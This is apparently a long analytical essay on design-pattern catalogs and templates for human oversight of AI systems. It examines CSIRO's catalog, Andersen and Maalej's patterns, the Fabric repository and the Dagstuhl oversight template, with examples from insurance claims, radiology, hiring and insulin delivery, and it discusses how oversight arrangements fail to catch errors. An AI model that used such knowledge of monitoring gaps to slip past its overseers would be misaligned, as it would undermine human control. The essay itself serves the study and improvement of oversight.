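The field for related patterns partly fills this gap by linking the switch to the RAI (responsible AI) Digital Twin, a simulation of the system meant to predict ethical risks. When it predicts one, it alerts the user, who can then turn the AI off. People need to know when to press the switch for it to be of much use, so this is the kind of link Alexander wanted in a pattern language.

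### Patterns for a bank's chatbot

Lu and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Australian bank Westpac, applied the early version of the catalog to a chatbot for financial services. They divided the chatbot's development into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and listed the tasks, the people responsible, the risks and the suitable patterns for each stage.

The catalog is at its best in the planning stage, where two of its patterns turn a vague principle into a rule that testers can check. Choices made before any code is written, such as a chatbot's name or tone, can offend or exclude customers. The pattern Ethical User Story asks the team to write down what a particular person needs, such as an Indigenous customer who wants answers in an Indigenous language as well as English. Verifiable Ethical Requirement then turns this need into the rule that every response must offer an Indigenous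 language option.

The catalog is less helpful with human oversight. Lu and colleagues say that when the bank's team designs the dialogue, it should consider handing conversations over to a human agent, but none of the patterns they list for that stage is about handovers. The bank still has to work out what triggers one, how long the customer may wait and whether the agent can correct what the chatbot has already said.

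The risks at the monitoring stage include unethical answers from the chatbot, and one of the recommended patterns is Independent Oversight. The catalog describes this as a board of outside experts who audit AI systems and investigate failures. Such a board might find out why the chatbot gave a customer bad advice, but it would be far too slow to stop the advice. The known uses that Lu and colleagues cite also fit the pattern only loosely. One is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents and is independent but doesn't specialise in AI. The other is a national AI committee that gives advice rather than auditing particular systems.

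Lu and colleagues present the chatbot as a real-world test of the catalog's usefulness. The exercise shows that a team can find a relevant pattern for every stage. But Lu and colleagues wrote the catalog and chose the patterns themselves. Other people might have chosen different ones or found the catalog too long to search. To learn whether the patterns make a chatbot safer, someone would have to count the harmful answers from chatbots built with and without them.

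### The same arrangement under two names

Andersen and Maalej (2023) offer a smaller catalog of ten patterns in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*. They looked for reusable solutions in the first 100 results of a literature search and also drew on their own experience of building such systems. Four patterns are about training a model, four are about running it, and two help people and models work together, for example by explaining individual predictions.

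In Andersen and Maalej's Recommendation System pattern, the software makes suggestions and an expert decides every case. In their Active Moderation pattern, the software decides the easy cases and sends the expert only those the model is unsure about. Their example is an online forum that has to decide whether to block a user.

If hospital software proposes a diagnosis and nothing happens until a doctor accepts or changes it, Andersen and Maalej would call this a Recommendation System. In CSIRO's catalog, it is an AI Mode Switcher with expert review of every decision. The doctor's work is the same in both, but someone who searched for one name would miss the other. Andersen and Maalej don't cite CSIRO's catalog.

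The duplication matters because the two entries contain different warnings. Andersen and Maalej warn that experts may blindly trust false evidence, and that the arrangement handles large workloads poorly because a person still has to make every decision. The hospital would want to know both, and neither is in CSIRO's entry. Andersen and Maalej's entry lacks CSIRO's warning about real-time systems.

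Active Moderation and CSIRO's entry both let the system carry out some decisions automatically and send others to a person, but they select the cases differently. Suppose a bank's model is 98% confident that it should refuse a mortgage and 55% confident that it should refund a ten-euro fee. Active Moderation sends the refund to a person because the model's confidence is low. CSIRO's entry has an expert review decisions in critical situations, which would presumably include the mortgage. A bank that treated the two patterns as the same could end up reviewing small refunds while the software refused mortgages without review.

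The name can also depend on how the system detects doubt. CSIRO's catalog calls the pattern Multi-Model Decision Maker if the system runs several different models and a person settles their disagreements, and Homogeneous Redundancy if the system compares identical components instead. The two catalogs overlap, but nobody could merge them by pairing up their entries.

Names also vary within CSIRO's own work. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes an Ethical Sandbox, which isolates an AI component so that it can't affect the rest of the system. The current website lists this pattern as the RAI Sandbox, although the AI Mode Switcher entry uses both names in the same line. The chatbot article uses the name Ethical User Story, but its summary table uses RAI User Story. The table also recommends Blind Testing and K-fold Cross Validation, which are missing from the article's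 list of the whole catalog.

More pattern names are coming. *Design Patterns for Safe Delegation*, a web catalog modelled on the Gang of Four's, lists 45 patterns for delegating work to AI. In *Patterns for a New Generation*, Corneli, Danoff and colleagues (2026) found it relatively simple to get ordinary chatbots to write patterns in a fixed format. Gray and colleagues have already had to sort out overlapping names for dark patterns, and doing the same for AI catalogs will quickly become a bigger job if authors don't record which existing patterns theirs repeat.

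### How the catalogs do on the four conditions

Both catalogs largely meet the first condition, common fields. CSIRO's fields for benefits and drawbacks are especially useful because readers can weigh one against the other. Andersen and Maalej's most useful field describes the human's role. For Active Moderation, it explains that the person labels a small number of problematic cases chosen by the system. CSIRO's format has no field for this, so a pattern's author may mention it in the solution or leave it out. But Andersen and Maalej fill in this field for only eight of their ten patterns.

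However, filling in the fields doesn't make something a pattern. CSIRO's *Human-AI Interaction Patterns* has the usual context, problem, solution and known uses, but its problem is a research question about which AI features mobile apps contain, and its solution is a classification of existing designs. Its known uses are design guidelines from Google and Microsoft rather than apps. CSIRO lists as a drawback that it has not assessed the designs' quality, advantages or disadvantages.

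Corneli and colleagues warn that following a template doesn't guarantee a good pattern. In their view, a candidate becomes a pattern only after people have repeatedly used it, reviewed the results and revised it in light of its failures. Their software nevertheless uses format as a stand-in for quality. It gives a pattern a confidence rating of 0.9 out of 1 if its text contains evidence and no further steps for testing it, and 0.2 if it contains neither. Because the rating depends on whether the evidence field is filled in, a weak anecdote could get the same rating as a careful trial.

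The second condition is consistent classification, and CSIRO's catalog has become less convenient for classifying oversight patterns. In 2022, Lu and colleagues rated each pattern's relevance to seven ethical principles, one of which was human control of technology. They later used Australia's eight principles, which have no heading for human control. The AI Mode Switcher is now listed under human-centred values, privacy and security, and contestability. To find all the patterns for human oversight, a reader has to look through product features, governance boards and development processes, and two readers would probably produce different lists. In describing their method, Lu and colleagues report no test of whether different people would match the same system to the same pattern.

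The catalogs do worst on the third condition, a common outcome measure. Lu and colleagues write that each pattern's consequences include pointers to metrics, but the AI Mode Switcher has none. Its first benefit, increased trust, would be a poor measure of oversight, because a kill switch that nobody can reach in time might still reassure passengers. Lu and colleagues distinguish trust, what people believe about a system, from trustworthiness, how well it meets ethical principles.

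Andersen and Maalej write that keeping a person in the operational loop has improved accuracy and reliability, but their entries give no figures. They ask whether the improvement is large enough to justify the work, and a catalog would need numbers to answer that. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. With Active Moderation, the system sends the 2,000 least certain decisions to reviewers. If these include 700 of the errors and the reviewers find 90% of those errors, they catch 630, or 63% of the total. With a Recommendation System, experts review all 10,000 decisions, which is five times the work. If the workload makes them careless and they find only 60% of the errors, they catch 600. If they stay alert and find 80%, they catch 800.

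Which pattern is better therefore depends on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes, and on how much people's attention drops when they have to check everything. Neither catalog has a field for these figures.

The fourth condition is a stated context. For the AI Mode Switcher, CSIRO's context is that AI systems should support human autonomy. This is a reason to want the switch, but it applies equally to a minibus, a hospital and a chatbot, so it doesn't help anyone decide where the switch would work. Andersen and Maalej give more useful contexts. They recommend the Recommendation System for difficult tasks with serious consequences where an expert has to decide, and Active Moderation for tasks that need more accuracy than a model can reach alone. A hospital could at least use this to choose between the two, although it would also need to know how many cases each doctor can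 check in a day.

### Whether anyone uses them

There are some signs that people use CSIRO's catalog. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises government bodies on technology, links to the catalog's entry on fairness metrics in two pieces of guidance, *4. Fairness* and *5. Fairness*. But the links don't show how many officials follow them, and fairness metrics assess the AI system rather than the people overseeing it.

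No published study appears to have measured whether developers who use either catalog build safer systems or oversee them better. Andersen and Maalej leave evaluating their patterns in practice to future work. In CSIRO's *AI you can trust, thanks to new reusable guidelines*, an interview from when the website was at a very early stage, a team member said that the team's social scientists were asking how to validate whether a pattern really creates trust. That is a good question, but it concerns users' trust, which a pattern could increase without helping to catch errors.

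Other aids for responsible AI have the same gap. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed how researchers evaluate tools such as design playbooks, software toolkits and documentation methods. Most evaluations tested whether people found a tool usable, and few tested whether it changed how they developed AI. People can like a tool and still not manage to use it, as happened with the Visitor pattern after the popular course in the 2004 software experiment.

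A fair test would also have to give people enough time to learn. Corneli and colleagues once hoped to teach methods for working with patterns quickly, but their conference workshops of 60 to 90 minutes were too short, and adding more procedures didn't seem to help. They had more success with postgraduate students in semester-long courses. If developers gained nothing from an hour with CSIRO's 60 or more patterns, the reason might be the short session rather than the patterns. But few development teams will spend a semester on a catalog, so its authors also need to find out how much a busy team can learn from it in an afternoon.

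## Oversight patterns found in deployed systems: the Fabric repository

CSIRO's team took its patterns mainly from published sources, as did Andersen and Maalej. Pattern writers more often look for the same solution in several things people have already built and write down what the cases have in common, which they call *pattern mining*. The oversight patterns in Fabric, a public repository of AI systems in use, come from roughly this method.

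### Three known uses

Pattern writers usually require at least three known uses, a minimum they call the Rule of Three. O'Reilly's *What Patterns Are* also requires the solution to have been useful each time. One success might be due to luck or an unusually good team, but three successes in different places make it more likely that the solution contributed.

Programmers were already arguing about the three-use rule in the 1990s. Derrick (1997), in *Caught in the pattern web*, reprinted a mailing-list debate that began when David Hooker had designs he believed were patterns but couldn't find three uses for each. He suggested publishing them as "proto-patterns" so that others could report further uses or offer something better. Tom Groot agreed, estimating that it took 15 years or more to work on three implementations of the same pattern. Another participant proposed sending each draft to three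 randomly chosen strangers, because a colleague tends to think like the author. Ralph Johnson, one of the Gang of Four, also welcomed proto-patterns but warned that even authors with three uses would probably get the forces wrong at first.

Pattern authors review each other's drafts in writers' workshops, but Riehle, Harutyunyan and Barcomb (2021) point out in *Pattern Discovery and Validation Using Scientific Research Methods* that the feedback is often only about presentation. They criticize the Rule of Three more harshly, as "convenience sampling", because authors use whatever cases they have at hand. A programmer who has worked only for banks could find the same solution in three banks and mistake a banking practice for a general pattern.

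Riehle and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, which they call the handbook method. Their main example is a handbook on how companies should manage the open-source code in their products:

1. The researchers choose companies that differ in size, age and market, and interview staff until further interviews add nothing new.
2. They label the important statements in the interviews and group the labels into patterns, keeping a link from each pattern to the statements behind it.
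3. They ask the interviewees whether the patterns are correct and complete.
4. They give the handbook to at least three organisations that want to learn the practice, preferably very different ones, and watch what happens.
5. They test individual patterns with controlled experiments or with surveys designed to test a prediction.

Each entry has a maturity status, which starts at "proposed" and can rise to "evaluated" and then "validated". The status depends on what tests the pattern has passed, whereas Alexander's asterisks showed how confident the authors were in a pattern.

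The third step helps catch misunderstandings but is a weak test of the practice itself, because people usually approve of the way they already work. The fifth step is the most informative and the hardest to carry out. A handbook can contain hundreds of practices, and testing all of them and their interactions would take far too much work, so Riehle and colleagues suggest starting with the patterns that have the most links to others. Their own sample entry, on managing software suppliers, is still marked "proposed".

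### Twenty systems and four levels

Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, documented 20 AI systems that organisations were using. Twelve came from the public sector, and eight were in health care. Over five months the researchers sent more than 80 invitations to people who develop, deploy or maintain such systems. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes. In most of them, one researcher asked questions while another drew a flowchart of how work passed between the software and people, and corrected it in response to the practitioner's comments. The practitioner later approved a written summary.

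The drawing was useful in itself, because some practitioners realised only halfway through the interview that their system contained more than one AI model. A questionnaire would probably have missed the second model and the question of who checks its output.

Jorgensen and colleagues sorted the systems by how a person can affect the final output:

| Level | Who decides the final output | Systems | Example |
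|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | The software | 4 | A tool blurs people in street photographs |
| Conditionally autonomous AI | The software, unless a check sends the case to a person | 4 | An insurer's software refuses some claims |
| Human-approved AI | A person accepts or rejects the output, or changes the input and tries again | 5 | Credit officers decide on loans the software has assessed |
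| Human-led with AI assistance | A person may use the output in a larger piece of work | 7 | A radiologist writes a report with the software's help |

They also recorded "institutional oversight", the rules and checks around each system. These range from a developer's ad hoc choices, through an organisation's practices and policies, to industry standards and regulation.

Most of the practitioners interviewed couldn't name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI, although they could name the regulations or industry standards they followed. Organisations that had bought their AI from another company had less control over how it worked. The technology chief was mainly responsible for governance in some organisations, and the risk chief in others. The team behind a local government chatbot had no specific AI governance in place when it built the system and was adding it later.

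All four autonomous systems were subject to regulation, the strictest institutional level, but strict rules may not cover whether a system's output is right. One of the four gives older people a report on their physical condition, based on a video of them exercising. The only regulation listed for it is data protection, which mainly governs how the organisation handles personal data such as the video and gives the user little assurance that the report's risk score is right.

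The human oversight levels can mislead too. The local government chatbot is at the highest level, but the human who "leads" is the resident asking the question, and no employee reads the answer before the resident does. A mental health triage tool is at the lowest level, although a healthcare provider reviews its report with the patient. Ranking safety by these levels would put the two systems in the wrong order. Jorgensen and colleagues provide a questionnaire for choosing a level, so two people could easily classify all 20 systems separately and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa.

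### An insurance claim from start to finish

The Insurance Claims Classifier handles car insurance claims. Its flowchart starts when a customer submits a claim. Simple claims go to the AI, while complex ones go straight to the ordinary claims system, where an analyst decides.

The AI then assesses whether the claim fits patterns it knows. If it isn't confident, the claim goes to an analyst. If it is, the AI writes a report, and the system automatically refuses the claim if the AI's confidence that the insurer should refuse it is above a threshold the insurer has set. Otherwise, an analyst decides. Customers can appeal against either kind of decision.

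The flowchart shows that the software can refuse a claim by itself but can't pay one, a difference that the label "conditionally autonomous" doesn't convey. An analyst must approve every payment, which protects the insurer, but nobody checks a high-confidence refusal before it reaches the customer. Jorgensen and colleagues list the resulting risk that an overconfident model may refuse legitimate claims.

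After that, the only safeguard is the appeal, which closely resembles the invented anti-pattern Waiting for Complaints. Suppose the software refuses 5,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused customers appeals, the insurer learns of ten errors and may believe its error rate is 0.2% when it is really 2%. An analyst who re-read 300 random refusals could expect to find about six errors. The Fabric entry doesn't mention any such check, and it doesn't give the threshold, the number of automatic refusals or the share of appeals that succeed.

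### Turning a case into an entry

Two of the radiology systems, one for chest X-rays and one for CT scans, have a more promising arrangement in common. The software marks possible problems on a copy of the scan. The radiologist looks at the original, then at the marked copy, and writes the report. The following draft gives this arrangement the invented name Original First and uses the main fields of a template from the Hillside Group, an organisation that supports pattern writers:

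| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Radiologists who see the software's marks first may rely on them too much. |
| Context | Software marks possible problems on scans, and a radiologist writes every report. |
| Forces | The hospital wants faster and more accurate reporting, but also an independent judgement. |
| Solution | The radiologist examines the original scan before looking at the marked copy. |
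| Resulting context | Unknown. |
| Rationale | Someone who has already formed an opinion may find it easier to notice the software's mistakes. |
| Known uses | Chest X-Ray Abnormality Detector, CT Scan Risk Detector |
| Related patterns | Random Re-reading |

Fabric supplies the context and solution, and most of the problem and forces. The rationale and the related pattern are guesses.

The entry has only two known uses, so it fails the Rule of Three. An author could fix that by broadening the entry. If the solution only required a clinician to review the software's output before using it, two more Fabric systems would qualify, one that drafts consultation notes and one that suggests settings for X-ray equipment. But broadening the entry would remove its most useful part, the advice to look at the original first.

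The cases should also be independent, but Fabric's readers usually can't check this because most of the organisations are anonymous. Two document-processing tools for human rights work list the same six institutional measures in almost identical words, so they probably come from one organisation. If the two radiology systems came from the same hospital, Original First would have only one independent use.

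The largest gap is under "resulting context", which should describe what happens after people apply the pattern. The interviewers asked what impacts each system had and how the organisation measured them, but the published entries give only the intended benefits and the risks. To fill in this field, a hospital would have to report how many of the software's errors its radiologists caught, how many they accepted, and how long they took. Until then, the entry counts as "proposed" on the scale of Riehle and colleagues.

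### Who agrees to be interviewed

Jorgensen and colleagues found interviewees through personal networks, research partnerships and Slack channels, then through referrals from those interviewees, and they acknowledge the resulting selection bias. People who are proud of their oversight are probably more willing to talk about it than people who know nobody reads the alerts. The counts therefore show which arrangements exist but not how common they are elsewhere.

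The researchers also could not verify what practitioners told them, and they note that organisations like to appear compliant. Even a sincere practitioner may describe the official procedure without knowing that busy colleagues skip it. The early interviews paid less attention to institutional oversight, and the researchers received varying amounts of detail when they followed up, so an organisation may have an audit that its entry doesn't mention.

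Compulsory reporting would reduce the selection bias, but US experience suggests that the descriptions would still be incomplete. Federal agencies have to list their AI uses in a public inventory, which had 3,611 entries for 2025. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) found that 44.9% of the entries for high-impact systems in use left the question about potential impacts blank. Only 18.1% reported established training for operators. Almost all of the blank answers about impacts came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which later completed its risk-management answers for most of its systems.

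The inventory is also a poor source of oversight patterns because the 2025 questionnaire dropped a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. The answer was "no" in more than 60% of the 2024 entries. Without that question, a researcher might be unable to sort many of the 3,611 entries for 2025 into Fabric's four levels.

When an organisation's working files are public, researchers don't have to rely on its own account of its work. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) reports an audit of open-source software projects, many of which now receive code written by AI. In the audit, 58% of projects had an instruction file for AI agents, but only 4% had any rule requiring evidence for AI-assisted or high-risk changes. These figures describe written rules, which people may ignore, and few hospitals or insurers could publish the equivalent files.

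None of these methods can show that a common arrangement works. Both radiology systems in Fabric also give each scan a priority score, so radiologists see the most urgent cases sooner. Jorgensen and colleagues list this under "organization best practice". *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts in England. The AI analysed X-rays throughout the trial but moved suspicious ones up the queue only on randomly chosen days.

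On those days the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients waited just as long for a CT scan, a median of 53 days, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly (44 days versus 46). Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals probably lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. They advise against this kind of prioritisation for chest X-rays requested by general practitioners. Prioritising CT scans might work better, and the trial didn't test whether reading the original first helps. The priority score would still have met the Rule of Three, because the five trusts alone provide more than enough known uses.

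### Untried proposals and rare disasters

A more basic problem with mining as a method for safety is that untried proposals have no known uses. A catalog that required known uses would exclude the X-ray audit and many ideas from AI control research, but would include arrangements that organisations designed for older and less capable systems.

Known uses also reveal little about rare, severe failures. Suppose an oversight arrangement has a 1% chance each year of letting through a disaster. If three organisations use it for five years each, there is an 86% chance (0.99¹⁵) that none will have a disaster. In that case, the catalog will list three apparently successful uses. To be 95% confident that the annual risk is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 years of combined use without a disaster, and the AI systems would have changed many times by then.

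The problem is worse for failures of a kind that nobody has seen. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) prove that no method can reliably estimate the total probability of all unseen outcomes to within a given percentage unless it makes assumptions about how outcomes are distributed. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* also points out that as a system becomes safer, dangerous events become rarer and provide even less data to learn from.

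One reply is to study near misses, which are much more common than disasters. In the lung cancer trial, the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended some action, such as a CT scan, in 4,994 cases. (Woznitza and colleagues give a total of 6,750, but this seems to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, a hospital could learn a lot from the 53 who had an X-ray that the radiologist called normal and the AI called abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had called it abnormal.

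But another 33 patients with cancer had X-rays that both the radiologist and the AI called normal, and their median time to diagnosis was 177 days. Reviewing cases where the two disagreed would not have found these patients. Studying near misses has the same limitation, because it only reveals errors that at least one safeguard catches, and a disaster usually requires every safeguard to fail.

According to *Precluding rare outcomes by predicting their absence*, the causes of one rare event often don't apply to the next, so it may be better to look for conditions under which such events don't happen. In oversight, one such condition is a limit on what the software can do. If the insurer's software really can't pay claims, no error in its judgement can make it pay out millions by itself. People can check this limit without waiting for a disaster, but it protects only against failures that somebody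 has thought of.

Simulated trials can provide evidence even for untried proposals. Researchers plant errors or dangerous actions and count how many the overseers catch, as Anthropic did with its approval prompts. With 300 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. However, these trials don't measure how often such errors occur in real work, and researchers can't plant a failure they haven't imagined. People may also be more alert in a short test than after years on the job.

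The simplest reply is to include untried proposals in the catalog but mark them as conjectures, which is the same idea as Hooker's proto-pattern. In the 1997 debate, Joe Davison compared patterns to trees and doubted that publishing the seeds would make many of them grow faster. Hooker answered that three farmers planting at once would have three trees sooner than one farmer planting them in turn. He was right about ordinary uses, because several hospitals could try the X-ray audit at the same time and compare results within a year or two.

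Even evidence from many hospitals might not show whether a pattern prevents rare disasters, so a single status such as "validated" could mislead readers. Radiologists using Original First might catch 95% of the software's everyday mistakes and still miss an unusual one that affects thousands of scans. An entry should therefore have one status for routine errors and another for rare, severe ones. For many patterns, the second status may always remain "conjecture".

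## A shared template for describing human oversight

The Fabric interviews covered some systems in more detail than others, so a gap in an entry may only mean that nobody asked. A standard form could reduce that problem. In the summer of 2025, 29 people from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week discussing human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the official report, describes a general framework as the seminar's main outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the framework into a template and fills it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

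The template is a form for describing one oversight arrangement, whereas a catalog entry describes a solution that several arrangements share. A hospital could fill in the template for the X-ray audit today without deciding which pattern the audit belongs to, even though the audit has no known uses and would fail the Rule of Three. But a completed form contains only what its author knows about one case, so it has no warnings from other hospitals and no advice on what to do instead. To find out whether two arrangements are the same idea, somebody still has to read both forms and decide which differences matter.

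### Two layers and a loop

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system, trains them and lets them intervene. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Handover*, the least demanding version, requires a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* requires the person to notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. *Synergy* also requires the person to leave good outputs alone, so that person and AI together ideally do better than either could alone.

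The template starts with the *task layer*, which describes the work that the AI does or assists. Its four fields cover the task, the AI system, the people who use it or are affected by it, and the organisation. The *oversight layer* has matching fields for the oversight task, the technology that supports it, the overseers and their organisation. One person can appear in both layers. For example, a radiologist belongs to the task layer when using software to read a scan, and to the oversight layer when overriding the software.

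Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of oversight:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- *Systemic oversight* looks for problems across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. A developer might notice drift and retrain the model.
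- *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might order retraining on the basis of patient reports.

The first two roughly match what Baum and Laux call synchronous and asynchronous involvement. Compliance oversight fits these categories less clearly, because Gaube and colleagues define it as real-time monitoring, but in their form for medical diagnosis it consists of periodic audits and responses to serious incidents.

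Each kind of oversight follows the same loop. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary. They then monitor the effect of any intervention. An intervention can also be a message to another layer. For example, an operator who can't fix a recurring fault might report it to the developers.

The loop adds four fields for each kind of oversight. A complete form therefore has 28 fields, four for the task and eight for each of the three kinds of oversight. Most fields have several suggested sub-points.

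### The hiring form

In the hiring example, applicants record videos of themselves answering interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an interview but may ignore them. The system's main weakness is the transcription, which is less accurate when the audio is poor and worse still if the applicant's first language isn't English. Transcription errors can lower an applicant's score.

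The hiring manager is also the real-time overseer and has a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician provides systemic oversight by watching performance and fairness measures for the whole system. Compliance officers judge whether problems others report amount to unfairness.

Suppose a non-native speaker with a cheap microphone applies and scores 35%. The tool flags the recording. The manager decides that a bad transcript could have distorted the score, watches the video and judges the applicant independently. The manager also reports the case to the technician, who may find that scores have dropped for other non-native speakers and stop the scoring model.

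This can go wrong at several points. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention, which apply to the hiring manager as follows:

- *Information availability*: The manager needs relevant information in time. The form lists the word error rate as a signal, but measuring it requires a correct transcript to compare with, which the company wouldn't have for a new applicant. The tool could only estimate it.
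- *Information detection*: The manager has to notice the warning, which is harder with hundreds of applicants.
- *Information interpretation*: The manager has to work out whether the score is low because of the microphone or because the answers were weak.
- *Oversight capability*: The manager needs the authority, skill and willingness to act. This manager may ignore a score, but only the technician and the compliance officers can stop the model.
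- *Intervention feasibility*: The intervention has to be practical. Watching the video is feasible for ten applicants but perhaps not for a thousand.

These preconditions build partly on work by Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), who argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. A tired or drunk overseer would lack self-control. The template has fields for an overseer's intentions and the signals they receive, but none for tiredness or how often they notice those signals. An author can therefore fill in every field without showing that the preconditions hold.

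Gaube and colleagues report that when they filled in the form for the hiring case, documenting the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread across two formally designated overseers. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. Readers can't trace this finding in the published form, which lists three groups of overseers and no thresholds. The risk is plausible, though, because all three groups have instructions to report to each other. If the manager reports an odd score and the technician waits for more reports, each may believe the other is dealing with it.

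Two of the other forms include a similar risk. The air traffic control form says responsibilities may be unclear between controllers and their supervisors, and the medical diagnosis form lists diffusion of responsibility among the risks of systemic oversight. A catalog could include this as an anti-pattern, perhaps named Someone Else Is Watching. But these forms are illustrations rather than records of particular organisations, so they wouldn't count as known uses.

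Overseers, too, want clear roles. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers. Participants often tried to recheck every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. One of the main needs they described was a clear understanding of their tasks and responsibilities.

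### Hiring and insulin delivery side by side

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures their glucose, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the background supply of insulin. Users still start the doses for meals.

These are the main entries from the two forms:

| Field | Hiring | Insulin delivery |
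|---|---|---|
| Goal of the task | Assess applicants' fit for a job | Keep glucose within a target range |
| Main risks | Unfairly low scores | Seizures or loss of consciousness from low glucose; ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids |
| Outcomes | Time to hire, later job performance | Short-term safety, long-term health, a manageable workload |
| Real-time overseer | The hiring manager, who also uses the scores | The patient, sometimes a parent or school nurse |
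| Signals | Transcription errors, audio quality, accents | Glucose trends, insulin delivered, physical symptoms |
| How often the overseer monitors | Blank | Continuously, several times an hour |
| How the overseer decides | Training, duties and discretion | Five options, from accepting the advice to turning off the automation |
| Real-time intervention | Ignore the score and assess the applicant | Change the dose, suspend the pump or check glucose by hand |
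| Systemic overseer | A technician | Clinicians, safety engineers and data scientists |
| Systemic review | Blank | Every quarter and after incidents |
| Compliance overseer | Compliance officers | Blank |

Both real-time overseers also use the system, but they have different incentives. The hiring manager is responsible for filling the job quickly, so watching every video in full works against the manager's own target. The patient suffers if the pump delivers too much insulin, and so has a reason to be careful. Comparing the two forms makes the hiring manager's conflict of interest easier to notice.

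The insulin form also has a problem that readers can see only by combining several fields. It describes monitoring as continuous, but the system often works while the user sleeps. Oversight then depends on an alarm waking someone, and the form lists depleted batteries and lost signals among the ways the alarm can fail.

Blanks are harder to interpret. The insulin form has no section on compliance oversight, although it notes elsewhere that authorities regulate these devices heavily. Gaube and colleagues let users leave out layers and sub-points that aren't relevant to them, so a blank may mean that a safeguard is missing, that somebody else is responsible for it, or that the author ran out of time. In Manheim and Homewood's form, an empty field would expose a gap. The template could also expose gaps if users had to write "none", "unknown" or "not relevant".

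It is also debatable whether the patient is an overseer. The seminar's report says that patients who use mental health chatbots are not considered oversight personnel, but the insulin form treats the patient as the main real-time overseer. The difference may be justified, since pump users receive training and have explicit safety duties. But someone who followed the report's wording could leave the patient out of the oversight layer, and the arrangement would then seem to have almost no real-time oversight.

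The forms have no outcome measure in common, and comparing time to hire with glucose levels wouldn't show which oversight works better. One of the seminar's working groups proposed more general measures, such as the AI system's performance with and without oversight and the time overseers take to resolve a problem, but the blank template doesn't require any of them. Only the air traffic control form has a section on evaluation, which ranks the number and severity of safety incidents above late arrivals.

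### Suspicious and trusting overseers

Some of the preconditions can be measured. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* for detecting errors and unfairness in AI outputs. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well an overseer can tell bad outputs from good ones and how readily the overseer calls an output bad.

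Flagging a bad output is a *hit*, letting one through is a *miss*, and flagging a good output is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that the overseer flags, so it equals the catch rate if the overseer flags them in time.

The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some evidence that something is wrong. Bad outputs usually give more evidence than good ones, but the two overlap, so the overseer sets a threshold and flags everything above it. In the standard model, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* also uses, the evidence from good and bad outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is the overseer's *sensitivity*, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold, or *criterion*, is c = −½[z(H)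 + z(F)]. An overseer with a higher c needs more evidence before flagging an output.

Suppose two hiring managers, Ana and Ben, check the same 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong. Ana is quick to suspect an error, while Ben gives the software the benefit of the doubt:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 93 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Misses | 7 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| False alarms | 278 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
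| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 | 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct judgements overall | 71.5% | 90.9% |

Ana has the better catch rate and Ben has the better overall accuracy, but they are equally good at telling wrong scores from right ones. If Ben lowered his threshold to Ana's, he would get her results without getting any better at telling them apart.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ana catches 24 more wrong scores than Ben but raises 218 more false alarms. If each flagged score takes 20 minutes to check, she needs about 80 hours more than Ben. Ana's threshold would make more sense for a patient deciding whether to distrust a glucose reading, because checking by hand takes about a minute and missing a wrong reading could cause a seizure.

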